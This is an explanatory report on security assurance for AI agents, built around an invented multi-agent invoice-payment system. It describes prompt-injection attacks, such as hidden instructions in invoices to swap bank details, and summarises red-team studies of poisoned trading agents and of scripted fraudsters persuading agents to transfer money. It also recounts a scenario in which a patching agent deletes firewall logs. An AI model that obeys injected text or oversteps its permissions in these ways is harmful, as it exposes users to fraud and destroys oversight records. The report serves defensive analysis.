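# Security assurance for AI agents whose behaviour varies

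## Security assurance and AI agents

Security assurance means giving people confidence, justified by evidence, that a system keeps its stated security properties. It is an old part of computer security, and most of its methods were developed for software that follows the steps its programmers wrote. An AI agent is a language model together with software that lets it plan, call tools and act towards a goal over several steps. Assurance is difficult for agents because nobody writes those steps beforehand.

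In a conventional review of a payment program, a reviewer reads the source code, finds every place where the program can send money, and checks what guards each one. If there are two such places and both test the account number first, the reviewer can approve the program and explain why. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, sets out the assumptions behind this and related practices. Code review depends on people being able to read the code closely enough to find its errors. Static analysis depends on inferring behaviour from the program text, and incident response depends on reconstructing what happened. As Dykstra notes, nobody ever had complete knowledge of a large system, but analysts could at least assume that the software they were examining took no part in the examination. That assumption does not hold for an agent that writes code, tests it and summarises the results.

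When an agent does the same payment job, the reviewer has no list of guarded places to check. Steinder and Franke (2026), in *Towards an Agent Operating System*, contrast agents with ordinary networked services, which exchange messages along paths that engineers have designed and validated. Agents work out their interactions as they run, so nobody can validate those interactions in advance. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, similarly argue that there is no fixed program to analyse, because the agent in effect composes many programs as it runs. The reviewer can still read the software around the model, which determines which tools exist but not when the agent will use them, in what order or with what inputs.

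### Assurance and controls

*Engineering Trustworthy Secure Systems* (Ross, Winstead and McEvilley, 2022), a handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines assurance as the grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved. NIST's catalogue *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* uses the term "security control" for the safeguards and countermeasures that protect a system and its information, such as a firewall or a rule that two people must sign a large payment. Assurance gives reason to believe that a control blocks or limits what it is meant to. The two overlap, since the catalogue also contains controls whose main purpose is to produce evidence about other controls.

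Ross and colleagues use the term "veneer security" for controls that come without assurance. Such a control appears to protect something and people rely on it, but nobody knows how it behaves under attack. They argue that this increases risk by creating false confidence. They put compliance alone in the same category. A completed checklist can inform a judgement about a system, but it is not enough to justify one.

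Ross and colleagues rank the grounds for assurance by strength, with assertion lowest, then testing and analysis, then structured reasoning that draws the evidence together. Testing ranks below structured reasoning because it can reveal errors but cannot show that none remain. This limit matters more in security than elsewhere. A test can demonstrate a functional claim such as "the program pays approved invoices". Security claims mostly concern what a system cannot do, or what nobody can force it to do, and no number of clean runs can demonstrate that.

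### An invented example

In this invented example, a company receives suppliers' invoices by email and handles them with three agents. A reading agent opens each invoice and extracts the supplier's name, the order number, the amount and the bank account. A checking agent compares these details with the company's purchase orders. A payment agent then prepares a payment and submits it to a queue, from which the bank collects it. The company also keeps a supplier register, which lists each approved supplier and its bank account.

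The company wants the system to keep two security properties:

1. No payment goes to an account that is not on file in the supplier register.
2. The payments against one order never add up to more than the approved amount of that order.

A single payment is enough to judge the first property, but judging the second requires a record of earlier payments. If two invoices for £6,000 each arrive against a £10,000 order, each payment looks harmless alone, but together they exceed the order's value and break the rule.

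### Claim, conditions and evidence

An assurance case is a document that presents the argument for a security property so that other people can audit it. According to Ross and colleagues, it contains one or more claims, a body of evidence, and arguments that link the two, with explicit assumptions. It also justifies the choice of the top claim and the method of reasoning. For agents, an assurance claim therefore includes the property, the conditions under which it holds, and the evidence for it.

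In the case for the first property, the control might be an ordinary program, with no language model in it, that stands between the payment agent and the bank queue. It looks up every account number in the register and refuses any that it cannot find. The conditions are that every payment passes through this program and that only two named members of staff can change the register. The evidence consists of a review of the program's code, tests with valid, altered and missing account numbers, and the permission settings, which show that no agent can write directly to the bank queue or the register. The argument is that if the lookup is correct and no payment can bypass it, then no payment reaches an account outside the register.

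The assurance depends heavily on the conditions. If someone later gives the reading agent write access to the register so that it can correct suppliers' old addresses, the lookup program will still work and its tests will still pass. But the agent can now put a new account on file, and the next payment to that account will go through. The first property is still literally true, because the account is on file, but it no longer provides the protection it was meant to provide.

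To avoid this trap, Ross and colleagues warn that claims should not merely restate the requirements, since that assumes the requirements were right and covered enough. The invoice system needs a claim above its two properties, perhaps that the company loses no money through payments it did not intend. The two properties then become subclaims, and whoever writes the case has to show that they are sufficient. They are currently insufficient, because an invoice from a genuine supplier, within the limits of a real order, satisfies both even if the goods never arrived.

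Evidence also has a scope. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) describes a ledger that matches each item of evidence to the deployment, test suite and task distribution it came from, and allows no transfer of evidence between deployments. Under that rule, a vendor's good test results from another firm's invoice system would add nothing to this firm's case. The rule is severe, but hard to fault where the tools, permissions and registers differ. A case can also reach a negative conclusion. If the evidence contradicts a claim or is insufficient to settle it, Ross and colleagues say the case should conclude that nobody should trust the system for that function until someone does further work.

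### The agent loop

Christodorescu and colleagues describe agentic computing as AI models calling tools in a loop on a user's behalf.

An agent's run starts with a goal, which a person can type in or an event can trigger. In this example, an email arrives, and the software gives the reading agent its standing task of recording the invoice. The software then assembles one long text from the agent's instructions, the task, descriptions of the available tools and anything it has fetched from memory. It sends this text to the language model, which produces a continuation. If the continuation has the form of a tool call, such as a request to open the attachment, the software carries it out. The model's text can then affect the world, because a tool may query a database, run code, send an email or pass a message to another agent. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a shared convention for connecting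 agents to tools, and Agent2Agent (A2A) is one for connecting agents to one another.

The tool returns a result, called an observation, which here is the text of the invoice. The software adds it to the earlier text and calls the model again. The next step may differ from the original plan. If the invoice has no order number, the agent may search the mailbox for one, though nobody told it to. The loop continues until the agent finishes the task, reaches a resource limit or the platform intervenes. The agent may also write to memory, a store that outlasts the task. It might note that this supplier prints order numbers in the footer, and the software can then give the model that note when the supplier's next invoice arrives.

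A trajectory is the whole sequence of actions and observations in one task. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, write it as observations o₀ to o_T and actions a₀ to a_{T−1}, with a reward or preference signal at each step. In this notation, an observation always follows the last action, and each action can depend on everything before it, so a small error can affect later actions. If the reading agent misreads one digit of an order number, the checking agent compares the invoice with the wrong order, and the payment agent relies on a comparison that looks sound. As Steinder and Franke note, nobody knows the length, cost or course of the loop in advance. With several agents, the loops also nest, since one agent's action becomes another agent's input.

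### Prompt injection

The model receives everything in the loop as text, some of it written by strangers. Prompt injection occurs when the agent reads text in its data and follows it as if it were an instruction from its user. The attacker doesn't need an account on the system. In the invoice example, a fraudster could send a document with an instruction for automated readers to replace the supplier's bank details, perhaps in lettering too faint for a person to notice.

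David C (2025), a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* why prompt injection is hard to fix. He compares it with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database executes them. Developers can prevent SQL injection because a properly built query keeps commands and data separate. A language model makes no such separation, because it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far. Developers can make attacks harder by training a model to favour its user's instructions or by marking untrusted passages, but David C doubts that such measures will ever remove the problem completely. He advises designers to limit what a successful attack could achieve, and suggests that a language model may be the wrong choice where a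 system cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

Christodorescu and colleagues point out that filtering out every outside instruction would not work either, because agents have to follow some of the text they meet. Tool documentation, for example, is supposed to change an agent's behaviour. An agent asked to summarise one item in a project tracker may also find that the item depends on another, and sensibly summarise both. In their view, the difference between a useful adjustment and an attack lies in where the new instruction came from and how far it changes the task, and current agents have poor means of establishing where an instruction came from.

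The problem has already reached widely used products. Qi and colleagues cite EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Microsoft has since patched. Specially written emails could expose sensitive data without the user clicking on anything.

### The trusted computing base

How much damage an injected instruction can do depends on which parts of the system its security relies on. The trusted computing base (TCB) consists of the parts that must work correctly for the system to be secure. NIST's glossary describes it as all the protection mechanisms, in both hardware and software, that enforce a security policy. A part is "trusted" in this sense if its failure would break the system's security, regardless of how reliable the part is.

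Engineers try to keep the base small because they need evidence about every part of it. The classic design is the reference monitor, a mechanism that controls what users and programs can reach. According to Ross and colleagues, it must be tamper-proof, impossible to bypass, always invoked and simple enough to analyse thoroughly. The lookup program in the invoice example is meant to be a reference monitor. The base for the first property then contains that program, the register, the permission settings and the machinery beneath them. The three agents are outside the base, so a payment to an unknown account still fails even if they misread an invoice or follow an injected instruction.

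Without the lookup program, the system would rely on a line in the payment agent's instructions that forbids payments to unknown accounts, and the language model would become an unreliable part of the trusted computing base. The second property requires a larger base either way, because some component has to keep a correct running total for each order.

Organisations can also misjudge what their base contains. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a scenario similar to the invoice system. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and reviews these permissions only once, at the start. An attacker then compromises a tool in the agent's workflow that everyone had considered low-risk, inherits the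 agent's privileges, alters contracts and approves payments. The logs look legitimate because every action took place under the agent's own identity. The security of the payments had depended on a tool that nobody had counted as part of the base. The agencies advise using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and paying invoices hardly fits that description.

### Three features that strain assurance

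Dykstra observes that a traditional assurance case relies on a fairly stable system, fairly stable evidence, and people who manage each change. Three features of agents make these conditions less likely to hold.

An AI agent can act differently each time it processes the same invoice, so passing a test once is only weak evidence that it will pass the next time.

A new model, tool or memory entry can reach one agent before the others have received or checked it, which leaves the company running a combination that nobody has tested.

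An agent chooses and revises its steps while it works, so reviewers cannot list the sequences of steps beforehand. *Securing Agentic AI* (2026) argues that security is a property of behaviour over time and across components. If so, approving each action separately is not enough.

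## What current security guidance covers and leaves out

Government agencies and industry groups have published a lot of guidance on AI security. Most of it recommends controls, such as limits on what an agent may do. Much less of it covers how to gather evidence that those controls work when an agent acts differently from run to run, is updated one part at a time, or plans as it goes.

### What the main documents are for

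NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) is a voluntary guide to managing the risks of an AI system throughout its life. Its four functions are Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Broadly, an organisation decides who is responsible, works out what could go wrong, measures those risks and acts on them. The organisation chooses its own technical methods. *STRIDE-AI* (2026), which proposes its own method for assessing AI security, describes the framework as an intentionally non-prescriptive vocabulary for governance.

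At the invoice company, the framework would lead managers to name someone responsible for wrong payments and decide how to measure that risk, but it would not tell them how many test invoices are enough. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes that NIST finished the framework before agents with lasting memory and free use of tools were common, and finds no agent-specific guidance on carrying out the four functions.

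The 2025 edition of a companion document, NIST AI 100-2, classifies attacks on machine-learning systems and lists defences against them. For models that make predictions, the main classes are evasion (altering an input so that the model misjudges it), poisoning (corrupting the data it learns from) and privacy attacks (extracting information about that data). For models that generate text, they are supply-chain attacks, direct prompting and indirect prompt injection. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) reports that NIST AI 100-2 also contains material on poisoned document stores and on malicious prompts that spread from agent to agent, but little on timing faults or on attacks against an agent's internal decision logic.

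MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of the methods attackers use against AI systems. It follows the design of ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue for conventional computer systems. A tactic is what the attacker wants at one stage, such as reconnaissance or stealing data, and a technique is a way to achieve it. In spring 2025 ATLAS had 14 tactics, and MITRE added 19 techniques, several of which involve planting false entries in the documents a model searches. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) says ATLAS has helped people match threats to defences.

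ATLAS relies on documented attacks. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists this as a limitation, along with gaps in how ATLAS covers agent orchestration, and notes that ATLAS does not prescribe controls. Nguyen and colleagues give ATLAS more credit because it attaches mitigations to its techniques, such as signing code and verifying model files. An organisation must still choose among these mitigations and work out how to check them. A catalogue of attacks also has no obvious place for failures without an attacker, such as two agents working from different versions of the supplier register.

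OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, wrote the five linked documents of its Agentic Security Initiative specifically for agents. They include a threat-modelling method called MAESTRO and a ranked list of ten risks. The list begins with attackers hijacking an agent's goal and ends with rogue agents that pursue goals of their own. Other risks include misuse of tools, abuse of identity and privileges, poisoned memory, insecure messages between agents, and failures that cascade from one agent to the next. OWASP recommends controls such as a policy check before each tool call, credentials that expire quickly, and staged releases in which engineers compare a new version's behaviour with the old one's. Unlike most older guidance, the documents assume that behaviour varies and that agents may assemble their tools while running.

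On 1 May, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) announced *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners. The guidance is for organisations that already have a security programme. Its appendix lists what they should have in place before they introduce agents, including least privilege (giving each user or program only the access it needs) and a tested incident plan. The Directorate and its partners sort the risks into five groups: privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability. They give separate advice on designing, developing, deploying and operating agents. For threat modelling, they refer readers to OWASP and ATLAS, but warn that ATLAS and OWASP's list for language models concentrate on model weaknesses and may miss attacks unique to agents.

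### A comparison of sixteen frameworks

The most detailed attempt to measure the gaps is a four-phase study by Nguyen and colleagues at Crew Scaler, a small organisation applying for charitable status. The study assesses how well existing frameworks cover systems made of several agents, and was published in March 2026 in response to a NIST request for information.

1. They wrote a technical description of current agent systems, which runs to 86 chapters and thousands of pages.
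2. They gave a generative model each component, boundary and pattern of operation in that description and prompted it to reason as an attacker. The model also had to explain why each threat differed from those already known for single AI models. This produced about 1,700 candidate threats in twelve domains. One professional with an NVIDIA certification in agentic AI then reviewed them, and the team revised or removed the ones that were redundant, misdescribed or out of scope.
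3. For each threat they wrote a search query and criteria for relevance. They also noted whether attackers already use it, whether researchers have demonstrated it or argued for it in theory, or whether it is only emerging.
4. They began searching the literature threat by threat. This work was still under way when they published.

The final list has 193 main items in nine categories. Most of the reduction from 1,700 seems to come from grouping, since many of the main items have several numbered threats beneath them. The team scored 16 frameworks against every item, giving 3,088 scores. A score of 1 means minimal guidance, 2 means moderate or indirect coverage, and 3 means a direct and specific mitigation.

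OWASP's initiative scored highest, covering 65.3% of items. Two less familiar frameworks covered 62.2% each: a generative AI toolkit from the US Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), and ATFAA-SHIELD, a set of threats and defences by two authors at Amazon Web Services. ATLAS covered 52.8%; a framework from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, covered 50.8%; and the NIST risk framework, assessed together with AI 100-2, covered 48.7%. The responsible-AI guidelines of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit scored lowest, at 6.2%. OWASP's initiative had the best coverage of threats in system design, and the CDAO toolkit had the best coverage of threats in development and operation.

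Across all 16 frameworks, memory poisoning had the highest mean score of any category, at 1.578. Non-determinism had the lowest, at 1.231, followed by data leakage at 1.340 and the exploitation of trust between agents at 1.369.

Nguyen and colleagues' non-determinism category also includes continual change and gaps in assurance, so the lowest score applies to all three features that make agents hard to assure. Some entries concern chance, such as an attack that works in 0.1% of runs and will probably escape an ordinary test. Others concern updates, as when an agent built for a tool with two inputs calls a newer version that expects three. A third group concerns planning. Suppose three agents each have a preferred way of breaking down a task, and choose it with probabilities of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.6. If the choices are independent, all three agents follow their preference in only 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.6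 = 0.336 of runs, so testers who examine only that combination miss what happens in the other two-thirds.

Five items scored 1 in every framework:

- attackers exploiting an agent's efforts to save resources;
- data leaking through the state of a Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method that samples many possible continuations;
- non-determinism in that same kind of search;
- non-determinism in hierarchical task networks, which plan by splitting a goal into smaller tasks;
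- "other" ways of exploiting trust between agents.

Three of the five concern planning algorithms that many agents, including the simple loop in the invoice example, do not use. The last is a catch-all category, and it is hard to see how any framework could have scored well on it.

### What the percentages mean

The published coverage figures are the share of items that score 2 or 3 on a scale that starts at 1, so a framework with no useful content gets 0%. If coverage were the mean score divided by three, that framework would appear to cover 33% of the threats, because its mean would be 1.

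The numbers for OWASP confirm this. It scored 2 or 3 on 126 of the 193 items, which is 65.3%, and it scored 3 on 28 of them. Every item contributes at least 1 to the mean, every covered item adds another 1, and every item with a direct mitigation adds 1 more:

mean = 1 + 126/193 + 28/193 = 1.798

That is the mean Nguyen and colleagues report. Dividing it by three would have given 59.9%. Although OWASP has the highest score, most of its coverage is moderate or indirect, and it offers a direct mitigation for only 14.5% of the items.

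The category means are easy to misread because scores start at 1. The mean for non-determinism, 1.231, is 41% of the maximum score of 3 but only 0.231 above the minimum. Each score of 2 is one point above the minimum and each 3 is two points above it, so between about 12% and 23% of the scores are 2 or higher, the level that counts as covered.

The study's results also contradict its abstract's claim that no framework achieves majority coverage of any single category. The table below gives the highest-scoring framework in each category and its mean, as the study reports them. The last column, calculated from those means, shows the smallest number of items the framework could have covered.

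| Category | Items | Highest-scoring framework | Mean | Fewest items covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and provenance | 19 | OWASP | 2.16 | 11 |
| Injection | 7 | OWASP, CDAO and ATLAS | 2.14 | 4 |
| Memory poisoning | 16 | OWASP | 2.12 | 9 |
| Trust exploitation | 34 | ATLAS | 2.09 | 19 |
| Workflow architecture | 16 | ATLAS | 2.06 | 9 |
| Agent-tool coupling | 21 | OWASP | 2.00 | 11 |
| Timing and monitoring | 12 | ENISA | 1.83 | 5 |
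| Data leakage | 34 | CDAO | 1.71 | 12 |
| Non-determinism | 34 | CDAO | 1.68 | 12 |

In six of the nine categories, the best framework necessarily covers more than half the items. The CDAO toolkit might also do so for non-determinism. Its mean score there is 1.68, and it scored 3 on only nine items in the whole study, so it must cover between 14 and 23 of the 34 non-determinism items.

A caption elsewhere in the paper contains a narrower claim, which may be the intended meaning of the one in the abstract. It treats a mean score of 1.6 as the point at which most frameworks cover a category meaningfully, and no category reaches it. But that threshold is a convention. Memory poisoning has a mean of 1.578, which is possible with anywhere from 29% to 58% of scores at 2 or above. The claim in the abstract is best ignored, but the 65.3% can stand as a description of how the team scored OWASP.

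### How far to trust the comparison

The threats came from a model reasoning about descriptions of systems, not from a record of incidents. Nguyen and colleagues state that the items are plausible attacks and not necessarily confirmed weaknesses in any product. Yet every item carries the same weight, so a remote possibility counts as much as a common and expensive attack. Only one person reviewed the 1,700 or so candidates, which is very little review for so many.

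The selection of threats also put NIST at a disadvantage. In the second phase, the team told the model to avoid risks that NIST had already addressed, including those in AI 100-2 and the risk framework. The team then scored those two documents against the list. Some of NIST's low score therefore results from the method, and 48.7% is a poor measure of how much of an organisation's whole security problem the NIST documents cover.

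The team did the scoring itself and does not report how many people scored each item or how often they agreed. The results depend heavily on where the team drew the line between minimal guidance and indirect coverage. For example, the US Government Accountability Office's 2021 accountability framework consists of practices and questions for auditors and, by the team's own account, contains no specific technical controls. It still received a 2 on 79 items, for coverage of 40.9%. A stricter scorer could reasonably have put that figure close to zero.

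Many of the items also overlap. The non-determinism category has separate items for LangChain, AutoGen, CrewAI and Semantic Kernel, four software kits for building agents. Three of these items say that an update makes earlier security tests invalid, and the same complaint appears under frameworks in general, evaluation and hardware. A security framework without advice on updates can lose points for each of these items. The category also includes an item on poisoned search results, which would fit better under injection or memory poisoning. Removing the duplicates would reduce the total and could raise or lower the averages.

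These faults make small differences between frameworks meaningless, and the order of the top three could easily change under another scorer. The weak result for non-determinism is more believable because other sources support it. *MCP-38* (2026) compares four frameworks with the threats to MCP, the protocol that connects agents to tools. It rates coverage as partial in OWASP's two lists, indirect in ATT&CK and absent in the NIST risk framework. One of its threats is the "rug pull", in which a tool changes its behaviour after someone has approved it. This fits several of OWASP's agent categories loosely and none exactly, so it is hard for an engineer to know which advice applies. The invoice company would face this threat if it approved a tool for reading PDF files in March and its supplier quietly altered the tool in June.

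### The case for established practice

In their joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend "aligning agentic AI risks and mitigation strategies with your organisation's existing security model". They want organisations to handle AI security within established frameworks "rather than treating it as a separate or standalone discipline", because AI systems run on ordinary software, hardware and networks and so face many of the same threats as other IT. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* likewise describes the existing control catalogue as a common foundation for managing risks to AI with methods similar to those for any software.

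The agencies' own scenarios support this view. In one, a company uses an agent to sort customer-support requests and look up accounts. The company adds another firm's scheduling component without properly reviewing its privileges, and the system checks permissions only at startup. An attacker who takes over the component can then use an old approval to call sensitive account functions, and move on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. In another scenario, an agent that installs software patches has write access to almost every file. Someone outside the IT team asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs.

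Checking permissions at each request, separating the billing agents from the others and denying the patching agent access to the logs would have blocked most of the damage at both companies, and none of these measures requires a theory of agents. Some of the problems that Nguyen and colleagues place under non-determinism can also be fixed without one. For example, servers that fetch "the latest version" of a program at different times can end up running different versions. Nguyen and colleagues recommend requesting one exact version by its cryptographic fingerprint.

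Established practice is strongest where a control can stop an action regardless of what the agent decides. It helps less when security depends on the model's judgement. If the reading agent misreads £1,600 as £1,900 and the order allows up to £2,000, no permission setting will reveal the mistake, because the agent was allowed to record that figure.

Much of this confidence in existing methods depends on the agencies' advice to "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never to grant it broad or unrestricted access. That advice excludes the tasks for which strong assurance matters most. The agencies open the guidance by noting that agents increasingly work in critical infrastructure and defence and support mission-critical capabilities. Organisations that use agents there have already gone beyond the agencies' recommended conditions.

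The agencies accept that an agent may act differently on prompts that appear identical, which complicates assurance, and that governance designed for people does not always suit agents. They write that current evaluations can be sensitive to small changes in wording and reflect only part of the conditions in real use, and that these limits can make reliable validation of an agent's security "nearly impossible". They also describe a failure not caused by any single bug, in which planning, retrieval and execution agents keep replanning, overload the system, accept one another's false outputs and finally select a malicious tool. For such cases they recommend analysing the whole system and the interactions between its parts.

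The agencies make a good case that established practice covers most of the controls an organisation needs, at least for modest tasks. They do not argue that it also covers evidence about the agent's own behaviour, and their remarks on evaluation suggest they would not claim that it does.

### Guidance since March 2026

In early 2026 there were no consensus standards for AI agents. Schlenoff made this point in a keynote for an American National Standards Institute innovation summit, on a timeline that ended in February with the launch of an AI Agent Standards Initiative.

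The joint guidance is the most substantial addition since Nguyen and colleagues published their comparison, and it gives some advice on each of the three features. For variation between runs, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest sampling several responses to the same prompt and changing test conditions, such as timing or the presence of other agents. For updates, they recommend keeping an approved list of tools and versions, checking it regularly, and having a way to return to an earlier version. For planning, they advise developers to define explicit control flows that keep an agent within its authorised objectives, but they do not discuss tree search or hierarchical task networks. They also warn of "sponge" attacks, which exhaust a system's computing power or memory, and advise limiting what an agent can consume. These limits partly address one of the five items that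 no framework had covered.

The agencies still give no rule for judging the evidence. They do not specify how many runs are needed, what failure rate is acceptable, or how to decide when an update has invalidated earlier results. A company could therefore follow all their advice on evaluation without knowing whether it had done enough.

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), the Canadian edition of the same guidance, came out on 21 July, and its page was last modified on 10 September. The main recommendation changed slightly, from adopting agents "with security in mind" in the May text to adopting them "cautiously". The Canadian edition also defines agentic systems as relying on a language model, while the May text allowed for other kinds of AI model. The restriction to low-risk and non-sensitive tasks is the same in both.

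NIST is also developing more specific guidance in the form of control overlays. An overlay adapts the general catalogue of controls to one kind of system by selecting and modifying controls, adding guidance and filling in values that the catalogue leaves open. An overlay for agents could turn broad advice into requirements that an auditor can check. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2025) began with a concept paper in August 2025, and its five proposed overlays include one for single agents and one for systems of several agents. In January 2026 NIST released an annotated outline of the overlay for predictive AI. On 20 October its project page still listed both agent overlays as proposals, with no draft of either. The title uses "Super Intelligence" because an executive order of 29 September told US agencies to use that term in place of "Artificial Intelligence".

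NIST is also revising its risk management framework. The White House called for the revision in a July 2025 plan, which asked NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, none of which bears on the security of agents. Other recent work covers what to do after something has gone wrong. For example, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) sets out ten voluntary practices that draw on existing cyber security frameworks.

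## Outputs that vary from run to run

AI agents are non-deterministic, so the same request can lead to different outputs or actions on different runs. Some of this variation is deliberate, because the software that runs the model makes random choices. The rest comes from rounding in the hardware, changes in the data an agent reads, and the agent loop, in which one altered step affects every later step. Engineers can remove some of the variation, with trade-offs. This makes an agent easier to test and investigate but doesn't protect it from attack.

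### Sampling and temperature

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score z, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature, a setting that engineers choose. The software then usually draws the next token at random according to these probabilities. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives the example of a customer-support agent whose next token selects one of four actions, with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The probabilities depend on the temperature as follows.

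| Temperature | Look up the order | Escalate the case | Ask for clarification | Deny the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.9% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| 1.0 | 63.7% | 20.2% | 14.2% | 1.9% |
| 2.0 | 45.3% | 25.5% | 21.4% | 7.9% |

A lower temperature makes unlikely actions rarer but does not remove them. At a temperature of 0.5, the agent still denies roughly one request in a thousand, which a short test would almost certainly miss. At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so most software picks the highest-scoring token instead, a method called greedy decoding.

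The random draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm that computes its whole sequence of numbers from a starting number called the seed. Hydari and Iqbal show that sampling is repeatable in principle, because two copies of a model with the same input, seed and numerical calculations produce the same text.

### Variation at temperature 0

On most model services, greedy decoding can give different answers to the same prompt. Testers often expect the same answer every time because greedy decoding involves no random draw. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) lists regression tests and model-graded evaluations among the practices that rely on this expectation.

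Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 still leaves 1,000. If the computer adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,000 + 8, which rounds to 1,010.

The rounding in a language model's calculations can change from run to run, mainly because a server processes requests from many users together in batches. The size of the batch affects how the software splits up the additions. Users cannot see how busy the server is, so the rounding seems to them to change for no reason. If two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny change in rounding can reverse their order. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, shows that it is mostly wrong to blame the parallel processors in a graphics chip (GPU) for finishing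 their additions in an unpredictable order, as many people do. When the lab repeated one matrix multiplication on the same data 1,000 times, the results were identical.

The lab asked a large Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the lab switched to batch-invariant software, which adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were the same.

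*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that, like batching, changing the number or version of the GPUs changes greedy outputs, especially in models that write out long chains of reasoning. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) tested OpenAI's service with fixed seeds over thousands of answers and found that differences were sparse and concentrated at a few token positions. Sparse differences can still matter to the invoice company. A smudged digit that could be a 6 or a 9 is likely to produce a near tie, and a single token then decides whether the reading agent records £1,600 or £1,900.

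### Changing data and long tasks

Even a perfectly repeatable model gives different answers to different inputs, and an agent's input includes whatever it has retrieved. The reading agent may search the mailbox for a missing order number and find one email on Monday but two on Tuesday. A database can also time out, which makes the software retry or take another route. Hydari and Iqbal point out that fixing the random seed does not stop a web page or a database row from changing.

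Small differences then grow because each output becomes part of the next input. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) measured this by running each configuration of coding agents ten times on a standard set of software repairs, which produced 60,000 trajectories. Runs of the same task often diverged within the first few per cent of their tokens and ended up with different repair strategies. Scores differed by up to 24.9 percentage points depending on whether a task counted as solved when any of several runs succeeded or only when all of them did.

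Agents' scores on office tasks also vary from run to run. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on one run of an expense-reimbursement task and 0.10 on another. A Gemini model scored 0.10 twice and then 0.70. A company that tried each model once could have judged either one better.

### How much security results vary

In *Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, Na, Wang and colleagues (2026) attacked a group of agents that read market news and decide whether to buy, sell or hold an asset. Their attack success rate is the share of days on which the attack produced the attacker's chosen decision, counting only days when the system had decided otherwise without an attack. To check how stable the results were, they reran 31 attack configurations three times each at temperature 0, on the same 50 combinations of asset and date. The success rates of two runs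 of the same configuration differed by 4.2 percentage points on average, and 90% of the pairs differed by 11 points or less.

Part of that spread came from the test software, which in some attacks chose at random which news items to corrupt. Na and colleagues also compared the decisions made under attack with those from a single original run without an attack, so some of the apparent successes may be days on which the system would have changed its decision anyway. More runs without attacks would show how often that happens.

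He, Han and colleagues (2026), in *SEA*, tested personal agents that can send money and read passwords. A second language model played a fraudster and tried to talk the agent into transferring money or leaking information. To check stability, they ran three models three times in each of two settings. In one setting the agent could check the fraudster's story with the user's family, and in the other accomplices confirmed it. The standard deviation of the attack success rate averaged 7.1 points and ranged from 0 to 11.5.

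The benchmark has only ten tasks for each combination of domain and difficulty, so one different outcome moves the rate by at least 10 points, and a deviation of 0 over three runs is weak evidence of stability. He and colleagues attribute the variation solely to the fraudster's changing dialogue. But the defending agent is also a language model and could also cause variation, and the design has no runs with a fixed dialogue to separate the agent's effect from the fraudster's.

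Other security tests have found both larger and smaller spreads. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) sent the same 50 harmful requests to one configuration three times and found a mean success rate of 35.3%, with a standard deviation of 12.9 points. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026) ran 60 attack cases three times and recorded 25, 25 and 29 successes, a standard deviation of 3.8 points. No single margin of error fits all these tests, because the spread depends on the number of cases and how many are borderline. Still, if a vendor tests a new defence with one run before and one after, and reports that attack success fell from 20% to 16%, the difference could easily be chance.

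### What variation breaks in the invoice system

Suppose the company's security manager sends the reading agent an invoice with a hidden instruction, sees the agent ignore it, and signs the system off. If the agent follows such instructions in 5% of runs, the test had a 95% chance of missing the problem. A fraudster who sent twenty copies of the invoice would have a 64% chance of at least one success, if the runs are independent. The manager would need repeated trials to measure that 5% rate. The lookup program, by contrast, is ordinary code, so one careful review remains good evidence for as long as the code and its surroundings stay the same.

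Regression tests run after each change to confirm that old behaviour still works, and many compare the new output with a stored one. With an agent, such a test can fail just because the summary now reads "£1,600.00" instead of "£1,600". It can also pass by luck when the change has introduced a fault. Hydari and Iqbal recommend separating differences in wording from differences in action. Here that means comparing the supplier, order number, amount and account, and ignoring the surrounding prose.

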